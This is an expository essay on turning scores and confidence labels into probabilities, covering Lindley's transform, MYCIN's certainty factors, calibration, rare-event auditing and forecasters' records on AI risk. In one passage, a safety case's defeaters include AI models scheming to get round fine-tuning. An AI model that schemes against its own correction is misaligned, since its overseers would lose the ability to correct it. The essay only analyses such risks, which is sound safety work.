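This is Lindley's transform, and it lies between 0 and 1 whatever the scale of the original score. Someone who believes the claim with probability *p* expects a penalty of *p* *f*(*x*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *f*(*x*, 0). Setting the slope of that expression with respect to *x* to zero and solving for *p* also gives the transform.

Lowering a score acts as a small bet against the claim at the same price. By adjusting several scores at once, the assessor can place any combination of small bets for or against the claims, at the prices that the transform gives. If those prices are incoherent, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that some combination of bets wins in every outcome, which here means that the adjusted scores always receive a lower total penalty than the original ones. Therefore, if no other set of scores would receive a lower total penalty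 in every outcome, the transformed scores must be coherent.

Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out Lindley's algebra for a claim with score *x* and its negation with score *y*. Changing the scores by *h* and *k* changes the total penalty by

- *f*′(*x*, 1)*h* + *f*′(*y*, 0)*k* if the claim is true, and
- *f*′(*x*, 0)*h* + *f*′(*y*, 1)*k* if it is false.

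Two linear equations in two unknowns have a solution for any pair of targets, including two negative numbers, unless their determinant is zero. If no small change can improve the scores in both outcomes, the determinant must therefore be zero, which means *f*′(*x*, 1) *f*′(*y*, 1) = *f*′(*x*, 0) *f*′(*y*, 0). This rearranges to *p*(*x*) + *p*(*y*) = 1, the negation rule. Lindley derived the multiplication rule similarly, with a penalty on conditional claims that applies only when the condition holds.

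### Squared and exponential penalties

With squared penalties, *f*(*x*, 1) = (1 − *x*)² and *f*(*x*, 0) = *x*². The slopes are −2(1 − *x*) and 2*x*, so

*p* = 2*x* / (2*x* + 2(1 − *x*)) = *x*.

The score is already a probability. The same is true of any smooth proper scoring rule.

The result is different for *f*(*x*, 1) = exp(−*x*) and *f*(*x*, 0) = exp(*x*). The slopes are −exp(−*x*) and exp(*x*), so

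*p* = exp(*x*) / (exp(*x*) + exp(−*x*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*)),

which is the logistic function of 2*x*. A score of 0 stands for 50%, 1 for 88%, 2 for 98% and −1 for 12%. On this scale, coherent scores for a claim and its negation add up to 0, not 1.

Suppose an assessor scores a claim 1 and its negation −0.5. These scores convert to 88% and 27%, which add up to 115%. The table compares these scores with 0.75 and −0.75, which convert to 82% and 18%.

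| What happens | Total penalty for 1 and −0.5 | Total penalty for 0.75 and −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| The claim is false | 4.367 | 4.234 |

Strictly, the exponential penalties break one of Lindley's conditions. He requires certain truth and certain falsehood each to have a single best score that is finite, but under these penalties certainty would need an infinite score. The argument from small bets still works for every finite score.

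### Penalties that reward something other than probabilities

The last section described Norton's example of 28 equally likely outcomes, in which a penalty with an exponent of 4 makes 25% the best score for each. Lindley's transform explains the strange total of 700%. For that penalty,

*p* = *x*³ / (*x*³ + (1 − *x*)³),

and a score of 25% converts to exactly 1/28. The scores aren't probabilities, but their transforms are, and they add up to 1. An assessor who instead stated the honest 1/28 for every outcome would incur a total penalty of 0.86 whichever outcome occurred, compared with 0.42 for stating 25%.

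Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, prove a general version. Other scores will do better than the assessor's probabilities on some finite set of claims if the penalty is smooth but not proper, its transform increases with the score, and the probabilities cover events that divide into ever smaller parts.

Goodman and colleagues also give Lindley's converse a firmer basis. If the transform increases with the score and the transformed scores are coherent, no rival set of scores can do at least as well in every outcome and better in some. Because the transform is increasing, each probability corresponds to a single score, which has the lowest expected penalty. A rival that did at least as well in every outcome would have an expected penalty at least as low, and no different set of scores can achieve that.

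Lindley's theorem avoids part of Norton's charge of circularity because it doesn't start from a proper rule. Changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 changes the conversion only slightly. But the theorem's conclusion is weaker, and Predd and colleagues complain that the transform "clouds the interpretation" of the theorem. Molinari reports two readings from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. If only comparisons such as "more confident in this than in that" matter, a score and its transform are two notations for the same belief. If the numbers capture something more, the theorem shows how much someone has to assume to conclude that beliefs themselves must be probabilities. The notation matters to someone who has to decide whether a risk is above or below 1%.

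### What fails without each assumption

**Smoothness.** Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the score and the outcome, which has kinks at 0 and 1. Between them, a small rise in the score increases the penalty on a false claim by as much as it reduces the penalty on a true one, so every score there converts to 50%. The kinks cause a worse problem, because a score of 0 has no single conversion. If exactly one of three outcomes must occur, scoring each at 0 gives a total penalty of 1 whatever happens, and no other set of scores gives a lower total in every outcome. Scoring each at a third, for example, gives 1.33. But 0 is also the only sensible score for a claim that can't be true. A conversion would therefore have to turn 0 into a one-in-three chance in the first case and no chance in the second.

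**Additivity.** If an organisation judges its assessors only by their worst error, giving three exclusive outcomes 50% each produces a worst error of 50 percentage points whatever happens, while giving them a third each produces 67. No other set of scores improves on 50% for each. But 50% each is also unbeatable for a claim and its negation, so a score of 50% would have to convert to a probability of both a half and a third. Goodman and colleagues show that smooth ways of combining penalties can have the same defect.

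**All claims share one penalty function.** This assumption lets a single transform convert every score. If the penalty function differs between claims, the transform can differ too. Unbeatable scores still convert into coherent probabilities, but the same score can stand for different probabilities on different claims. Suppose an assessor faces squared penalties on every claim, except that the penalty for underrating a real danger is nine times as large on a claim about a biological attack. For a score *x*, the penalty on that claim is 9(1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false, and the transform is *x* / (9 − 8*x*). A score of 0.5 then stands for 10% on that claim and 50% on the others. Multiplying both penalties by nine would leave the transform unchanged, because the factor cancels.

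This case is realistic because safety workers have good reason to fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. A cautious assessor's 50% could be a reasonable response to unequal penalties and still be a bad estimate of the probability.

Lindley assumes that every claim is either true or false. "The model refused the request" may be neither if the model only partly answered. Some logics allow a claim to be neither true nor false, and others allow it to be both. If a claim can be both, it and its negation have three possible outcomes: only the claim is true, only the negation is true, or both are. The algebra for the negation rule then has three equations in two unknowns. These may have no solution even when the determinant for the original two outcomes isn't zero, so the proof fails.

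### Molinari's extension

Molinari repairs the argument by replacing the usual rules of probability with rules from the logician Jeff Paris that don't mention negation:

- A claim that is true in every possible case gets 1, and a claim that is never true gets 0.
- If *A* implies *B*, then *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*).
- *P*(*A* and *B*) + *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*).

Molinari proves that if no rival beats a set of scores, their transforms obey these rules. The proof requires every claim to count as either 1 or 0 for scoring, even if the logic has more than two categories. For example, a claim that is neither true nor false might count as 0, and a claim that is both might count as 1. "*A* and *B*" must count as 1 exactly when both parts do, and "*A* or *B*" exactly when at least one does. One claim implies another if the first never has a higher value than the second.

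Under these conditions, two claims produce at most four different patterns of penalties, however many categories the logic has. Molinari applies Lindley's method to four equations in four unknowns. The unknowns are the changes to the scores for *A*, *B*, "*A* and *B*" and "*A* or *B*". Setting the determinant to zero gives Paris's addition rule.

Under this extension, the converted scores for a claim and its negation need not add up to 100%. They can add up to less in a logic with gaps, where both may count as 0, and to more in a logic that allows a claim to be both true and false. Suppose an assessor gives 50% to "the model refused" and 30% to "the model did not refuse". Those scores are incoherent under ordinary logic, but they make sense if the remaining 20% covers answers that were neither. The assessor would have to explain that convention, since readers couldn't infer it from the scores.

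The extension doesn't cover partial truth. If a half-true answer counts as 0.5, the assessor also needs a penalty for claims with that value, but the transform uses only the slopes for 0 and 1. Molinari leaves open whether a more general transform exists.

### A rating with no stated penalty

If a report gives "confidence 7 out of 10" without stating a penalty, readers can't tell which probability the rating corresponds to. The table divides the rating by ten and converts the result to a probability under three of the penalties above.

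| Penalty if true / if false | Score of 0.1 | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − *x*)² / *x*² | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| (1 − *x*)⁴ / *x*⁴ | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |
| 9(1 − *x*)² / *x*² | 1.2% | 10% | 21% |

Any other conversion *c*(*x*) that rises continuously from 0 to 1 is also possible, because it is the transform of penalties with slopes of *c*(*x*) on false claims and *c*(*x*) − 1 on true ones. A 7 out of 10 could therefore stand for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that a conversion exists for scores that no rival scores can beat, but finding it requires knowing the penalty or having enough outcomes to estimate the conversion. Someone who has never faced a penalty also has little reason to give unbeatable scores.

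An auditor who doesn't know the penalty can still rule out every increasing conversion to probabilities if one claim scores higher than another claim that it implies. An increasing conversion would keep that order, but a claim can't be more probable than one it implies. The assessor in the last section gave 5% to harm by one route and 3% to harm by any route, so no increasing conversion can turn those scores into coherent probabilities.

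Goodman and colleagues also prove that if scores are probabilities on another scale, then whenever two claims have the same score, their negations must too. Assessor 2's ratings in the first section's table of five models fail this test, so they can't be probabilities on any single scale. The assessor gave "broken" 60% for both model A and model D, but gave "hold" 40% for A and 60% for D.

A related test compares combined claims. Suppose *X* scores higher than *Y*, and neither can be true together with *Z*. Then "*X* or *Z*" must score higher than "*Y* or *Z*", because *Z* adds the same amount to both once the scores are converted to probabilities.

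Scores that look incoherent can still be probabilities on another scale. If an assessor squares every probability, 60% and 40% become 36% and 16%, which add up to 52%, but taking square roots recovers the original numbers. Goodman and colleagues use powers of probabilities to show that some belief functions, a rival way of measuring uncertainty, are also probabilities on another scale, so Lindley was wrong to reject them all.

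### MYCIN's certainty factors

In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged researchers who used other methods, claiming that probability could do better anything those methods could do. One of the best-known alternatives was the "certainty factor", which Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. Many AI researchers at the time had doubts about using probability for degrees of belief. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

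Each of MYCIN's rules has the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis" and carries a certainty factor between −1 and 1. Positive factors raise belief in the hypothesis and negative factors lower it. When two pieces of evidence with factors *a* and *b* bear on the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them as follows:

- If both are positive, the result is *a* + *b* − *ab*.
- If both are negative, it is *a* + *b* + *ab*.
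- If they have opposite signs, it is (*a* + *b*) / (1 − *m*), where *m* is the smaller of the two sizes, ignoring the signs.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1985) gives the example of guessing whether someone is an extrovert. Liking parties has a certainty factor of 0.8, and liking solo backpacking trips has a certainty factor of −0.5. Together they give (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

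Certainty factors fail Lindley's test if they are supposed to be degrees of belief. Before any evidence arrives, every hypothesis has a factor of 0. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, that 0 would have to convert to 1/2 for a hypothesis and its negation, but to 1/3 for three exclusive hypotheses, one of which must be true.

MYCIN's certainty factors were meant to measure changes in belief, however, so they should be tested as changes. Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive factor as the rise in probability divided by the largest possible rise, and a negative factor as the fall divided by the largest possible fall. Heckerman showed that this definition makes the order of the evidence matter. For example, a hypothesis might start at 40%, with two pieces of evidence whose factors are 0.7 and −0.5. If the positive evidence comes first, the probability rises to 82% and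 then halves to 41%. In the opposite order, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. Combining the factors first by MYCIN's rule gives 0.4, which would raise the probability from 40% to 64%.

### Heckerman's reinterpretation

Heckerman set the original definition aside and started from the properties its creators wanted. For example, the order of evidence shouldn't matter, a factor of 0 should change nothing, and equal and opposite factors should cancel out. He proved that any probabilistic measure with these properties must be a rescaled likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by this ratio gives its odds given the evidence.

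One such rescaling exactly reproduces MYCIN's rule for combining evidence. A positive factor *c* means a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − *c*), and a negative factor means a ratio of 1 + *c*. In the extrovert example, 0.8 means a ratio of 5 and −0.5 means a ratio of ½. Their product is 2.5, which converts back to a factor of 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. The order of the evidence also stops mattering. The factors 0.7 and −0.5 multiply the odds by 3.33 and 0.5, which takes a hypothesis from 40% to about 53% in either order.

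So a rule that its inventors justified as an approximation is Bayes' theorem on another scale. Other scales are possible, and Heckerman worked mainly with one in which a likelihood ratio of λ has the factor (λ − 1) / (λ + 1). On that scale, a factor of 0.8 means a ratio of 9 instead of 5, which takes a hypothesis from 50% to 90% instead of 83%. Even when the scale is known, converting a factor to a probability requires a starting probability. A ratio of 5 takes a hypothesis from 50% to 83%, but from 1% to only about 5%.

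MYCIN's experts weren't given a clear scale. The system's builders asked both for a final belief, with questions such as "Given *E* how strongly do you believe in *H*?", and for a change in belief, with questions such as "How strongly does *E* confirm *H*?" Heckerman suggested asking experts to imagine that the hypothesis starts at 50% and to state its probability after seeing the evidence. On his main scale, the certainty factor is then twice that probability, minus 1.

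### The assumptions inside the rule

Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted rules to be modular, so that each rule could keep the same certainty factor regardless of the other evidence in the system. Heckerman showed that this assumes conditional independence: once it is known whether the hypothesis is true or false, observing one piece of evidence must not change the probability of another.

Suppose two pieces of evidence each have a certainty factor of 0.8, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5. MYCIN combines the two factors into 0.96, which corresponds to a ratio of 25 and raises a probability of 50% to 96%. If the second piece repeats the first, as when two evaluations of an AI model use the same test prompts, the correct ratio is still 5 and the correct probability is 83%.

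The assumption also causes trouble when there are three or more exclusive hypotheses, as there usually are in medicine. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three infections. Once the third is ruled out, conditional independence requires a new symptom to be equally likely whatever else the doctor knows. But earlier evidence might also have ruled out the first or the second. The symptom would therefore have to be equally likely with either, so it could never help the doctor tell them apart.

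MYCIN also chains rules together, so that one hypothesis serves as evidence for another, but its arithmetic for doing this has no probabilistic interpretation. Suppose being an extrovert has a factor of 0.4 for doing social work. If someone likes parties and solo backpacking, the factor for being an extrovert is 0.6, and MYCIN multiplies the two to get 0.24 for doing social work. If the person is known only to like solo backpacking, the factor for being an extrovert is −0.5. MYCIN replaces negative values with 0 before multiplying, so the result is 0, which means no change in belief about social work. Heckerman's method gives −0.2 if not being an extrovert has a factor of −0.4 for doing social work. A rule needs two numbers, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false, but MYCIN stores only the first.

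Despite all this, MYCIN performed as well as human experts. Heckerman cites a sensitivity analysis by Gregory Cooper and William Clancey, who found that changing the certainty factors had little effect on its performance. This is reassuring about the treatments MYCIN recommended, but it is weak evidence that the certainty factors were accurate, because a system can do well with bad scores if even large changes to them barely affect its performance. When a decision depends on whether a risk exceeds 1%, an error in the score can change the decision.

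Shortliffe later reviewed the certainty-factor method with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They described its theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks, which represent the links between claims in a similar way but calculate with ordinary probabilities.

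## Whether confidence labels are calibrated

If a report states no penalty for its scores, readers can learn what the scores mean only from outcomes. Someone has to record the claims, wait until the truth is known and count how many claims with each score were true. This count tests the calibration of stated probabilities. It tests the calibration of a label such as "high confidence" only if the assessor gave the label a number or range in advance, such as 80% to 95%. Otherwise the count gives the label a meaning it didn't have before.

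### The reliability curve and the Brier score

A reliability curve plots observed frequency against stated probability. If an assessor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Suppose an assessor gives each of ten AI models a probability that outsiders will jailbreak it within a month.

| Stated probability | Models | Jailbroken | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
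| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Both points lie below the diagonal because the assessor overestimated the danger in both groups. The average Brier score is 0.17. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that this average splits exactly into three parts:

average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Here it is 0.1² = 0.01.
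- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, which is the share of all the claims that came true. The base rate is 50%, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. It lowers the penalty because it measures how well the assessor separated the true claims from the false ones.
- Base-rate uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. Here it is 0.25. It depends on the claims and not on the assessor.

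Together these give 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

An assessor who said 50% for all ten models would have no calibration error but also no resolution, and would score 0.25. These estimates would not help anyone decide which model to hold back. Dawid (1982) makes the same point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

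With only ten claims, luck could explain the whole calibration error. Even if the true chances were exactly 90% and 30%, luck would produce an average error of 0.03, three times the error in the example.

Resolution depends only on observed frequencies, so an auditor can calculate it for labels without numbers. If the assessor had written "likely" and "unlikely" instead of 90% and 30%, resolution would still be 0.09. An auditor can also check whether claims with stronger labels came true more often.

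### Turning labels into probabilities

The simplest conversion gives each label its observed frequency. Suppose a company's records contain 110 resolved claims with four labels.

| Label | Claims | Came true | Frequency | After isotonic fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 20 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate | 30 | 18 | 60% | 56% |
| Fairly high | 20 | 10 | 50% | 56% |
| High | 40 | 34 | 85% | 85% |

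"Moderate" claims came true more often than "fairly high" ones, probably by chance because there were few claims. Isotonic fitting assigns each label a probability, matching the outcomes as closely as possible without letting the probability fall as the label gets stronger. Because these two labels are out of order, it pools them, and both get 56% (28 true claims out of 50). The estimates are still rough. Even with 40 claims, the 95% confidence interval for "high" runs from about 70% to 94%.

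Logistic fitting suits numerical scores. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the score *x*, *a* + *bx*, with *a* and *b* estimated from the outcomes. If the fit gave *a* = −3 and *b* = 0.6, a score of 5 out of 10 would mean a probability of 50%, a 7 would mean 77% and a 9 would mean 92%. The exponential penalties in Lindley's theorem give a conversion of this form, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. Logistic fitting needs less data than isotonic fitting because it estimates only two numbers, but its results will be misleading if the true relation between the score and the log odds isn't linear.

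Forecasters already correct their numbers in these ways. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting system from language models and added statistical calibration to counter the models' biases. The system matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on the public benchmark ForecastBench. It also searched the news and used a supervising agent to reconcile conflicting forecasts, so calibration alone doesn't explain the result. Researchers can calibrate AI graders' confidence scores in the same way.

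A conversion from labels to probabilities may fail on a new kind of claim, even if the assessor can still tell true claims from false ones as well as before. Suppose an assessor gives the label "high" to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If half of the claims are true, 80% of those labelled "high" are true. On a new subject where only 10% of claims are true, the share falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. The assessor may also be worse at telling true from false on the new subject, and nobody can measure that until some of the new claims turn out true or false.

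According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how their performance declines on other types. Safety cases contain many conditional claims, and tests about a year before the post found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

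### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Dawid proved that anyone with coherent probabilities must expect those probabilities to be calibrated. In his setting, a forecaster gives a probability every day for the next day's event, using everything known so far, including how earlier forecasts turned out. An auditor selects forecasts by any rule that doesn't depend on the outcome of the forecast being selected. The auditor might pick every forecast near 30%, or every forecast made after a rainy day. The forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency for the selected forecasts will shrink to zero as their number grows without limit.

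The proof treats each error, the outcome minus the stated probability, as the result of a fair bet, because its expected value under the forecaster's own probabilities is zero, whatever happened before. Dawid divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adds up the results. The variance of the running total can't exceed π²/24, because each error has a variance of at most 1/4 and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. The total must therefore converge to a finite value, and a standard lemma shows that the average error then goes to zero.

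Suppose that each day a forecaster names a median for the next day's temperature, meaning a value it is equally likely to exceed or fall below, and that 80 of the first 100 temperatures are above their medians. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Yet a coherent forecaster must still give a 50% chance that tomorrow's temperature will exceed its median, because the forecaster chose that median knowing the whole record. Saying 80% instead would give one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid concludes that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent, and says his confidence in coherence as a universal standard is "shaken". He thinks forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical program, which they would modify or replace if its forecasts were repeatedly wrong.

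Joseph Kadane, replying to Dawid, accepted the theorem but thought the forecaster it describes could not exist. To have that forecaster's probability distribution, a person would have to anticipate every future observation and discovery and decide in advance how to respond to each.

Kadane's reply removes most of the difficulty for AI risk assessors. None of them has worked out in advance how to respond to every possible track record, so they can learn from a bad one. *The calibration question* allows that people may attribute some bad results to luck, if they weigh this against how little they know. An assessor who recalibrates should also remember Dawid's warning that a good overall curve doesn't guarantee good results on every subset. For example, overconfidence about cyberattacks could cancel out underconfidence about biological weapons.

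### Rewards for hedging

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) objects to judging forecasters by their calibration. He argues that in the long run, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is sure of being calibrated. In the short run, it rewards forecasters for hiding what they know.

An assessor judged by calibration alone can score better by hedging than by answering honestly. Suppose an assessor knows that exactly one of two models will be jailbroken and is 90% sure that it will be model A. Saying 50% for each guarantees a calibration error of zero. The honest answers, 90% and 10%, give an error of 0.01 if the assessor is right and 0.81 if not, for an expected error of 0.09. The full Brier score, where lower is better, favors the honest answers because its expected value is 0.09 for them and 0.25 for the hedged ones.

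*Accuracy and Calibration*, by Williams and Pettigrew, makes a more modest use of calibration. It takes up Frank Ramsey's example of someone who faces a tray of toadstools, can't tell which are wholesome and has to give each the same probability of being so. Ramsey held that the best choice is the proportion that are wholesome. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a measure of accuracy that is continuous and adds up over claims ranks this choice best on every such tray if and only if it comes from a strictly proper scoring rule. Norton's penalty with an exponent of 4 fails this test, since with one wholesome toadstool in 28 it ranks 25% above 1/28. The result partly answers Norton's charge that the case for proper rules assumes its own conclusion, though a sceptic could still ask why the proportion is the best choice.

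### Rare events

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who has observed no events can rule out a rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence only if *n* is large enough to bring this chance below 5%.

| Rate to rule out | Independent cases needed, with no events |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

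A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate. A single event raises the requirement for 1% from 299 cases to 473.

Collecting this many cases is feasible when each case is a test prompt, but not when each is a year in which a company has a frontier model on the market. Such cases are also not independent, because companies use similar training methods and face the same attackers. If 300 deployments amounted to only ten independent cases, a record with no failures would rule out only risks above 26%. That record would be consistent with a "very low" risk, but also with risks that few people would call low.

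A record in which no dangers occurred can show that a forecaster set risks too high. If a forecaster gave each of 299 independent dangers a 1% probability and none occurred, the forecaster was probably too pessimistic.

### Claims that resolve

Many narrower claims in AI risk work can be checked against outcomes, most clearly forecasts of measured capabilities. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, against 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes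 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Later evaluations can also settle whether an earlier judgment was right. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier, and by September it believed that the model had. A company that recorded a probability each time it wrote "cannot rule out" could compare those probabilities with how often the suspicion proved right. It would need someone outside the company to judge the outcomes, however, because OpenAI made both the original judgment and the correction in this case.

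Incidents can settle claims that safeguards will hold for a stated period, provided somebody notices the failures. Conditional claims are harder to settle. For example, the cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues study includes a claim that the developer will take the system offline within a day of the top claim becoming false, and this can be tested only if the top claim becomes false.

Every scored claim also needs an unambiguous definition, which can differ from what the assessment is meant to address. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An assessor could be calibrated on a hundred such questions and still have no track record of predicting whether an AI system will cause harm.

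### The record of experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and about shorter-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

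| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By the conjunction rule, the superforecasters' figures imply a probability of at most 2.3%, their smallest single figure, that all four outcomes would occur. If the outcomes were independent, the probability would be 1 in 32,000, but they surely were not, because the same general progress drove all of them. The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress, and the experts did so to a lesser degree, but four related surprises are weak evidence of how far off either group would be on other questions.

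Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Raising all the technology forecasts to correct for the AI error would have made these forecasts worse.

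Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

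The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views about long-term risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The records therefore give little reason so far to prefer an accurate participant's estimate of extinction risk to an inaccurate one's.

### A panel of simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues wanted reproducible probabilities for claims that have no outcome data. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers, and revise their estimates over several rounds. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts, with 40 assigned roles such as technology futurist and macroeconomist.

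Each simulated expert gave a probability. If the standard deviation across the panel was below ten percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise the experts saw all the answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward experts whose answers had changed less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The questions had appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, whose predictions were more extreme. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

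They then asked about eight defeaters from the cyber safety case. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the worries that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that developers have incentives not to shut a system down (67%). The eighth, that models might scheme and get round fine-tuning (further training), received 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues use probabilities of this kind to decide which doubts to tackle first and to calculate confidence in the top claim.

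The design has several weaknesses as a source of calibrated numbers. Fifty instances of one model share its training and blind spots, so they are far from equivalent to fifty independent experts. Showing them one another's answers makes those answers converge whether or not they are right, and weighting by stability favors experts that won't revise their answers. The small variation between runs shows that the method is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. The panel's better calibration on Metaculus questions may partly reflect caution, since probabilities nearer the middle can reduce calibration error while being less informative.

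The move from Metaculus questions to defeaters is a bigger problem. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date and no test that would settle it, so no outcome could show whether 71% was too high. It is also a different kind of claim from those used to check the panel, which is when a fitted conversion is least trustworthy. The percentages describe a template rather than a finished case for a particular model, and Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the safety case would mitigate or remove most of these defeaters.

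Current models would make a much stronger panel. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024, which the institute acknowledges. AI systems have also done well in other contests. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten Metaculus professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Better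 models could remove much of the error on questions that resolve, but a vague defeater would still have no outcome to score forecasts against.

### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI existential risk have no sound basis. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

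An inductive estimate relies on a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers have one for car accidents, but none exists for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model of how the event comes about. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable model exists.

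That leaves subjective judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify trusting someone's estimate of extinction risk without an explanation, though it might for other forecasts. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and the outcome would come too late to score anyone. They add that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who overestimate small risks. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities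 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. To be 95% sure that F gets the better score, an auditor would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

Those figures overstate the difficulty because they include luck on the ordinary questions, which is much larger than the small difference between the forecasters on the unlikely ones. If both forecasters answer the same questions and the auditor compares them question by question, that luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule, and F and G disagree on only about 1,000 of them. If the events that G puts at 1% were really one-in-a-million events, a few hundred independent ones would be enough to reveal the error. The real obstacle for extinction is still the missing reference class,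 because no such set of comparable, independent events exists.

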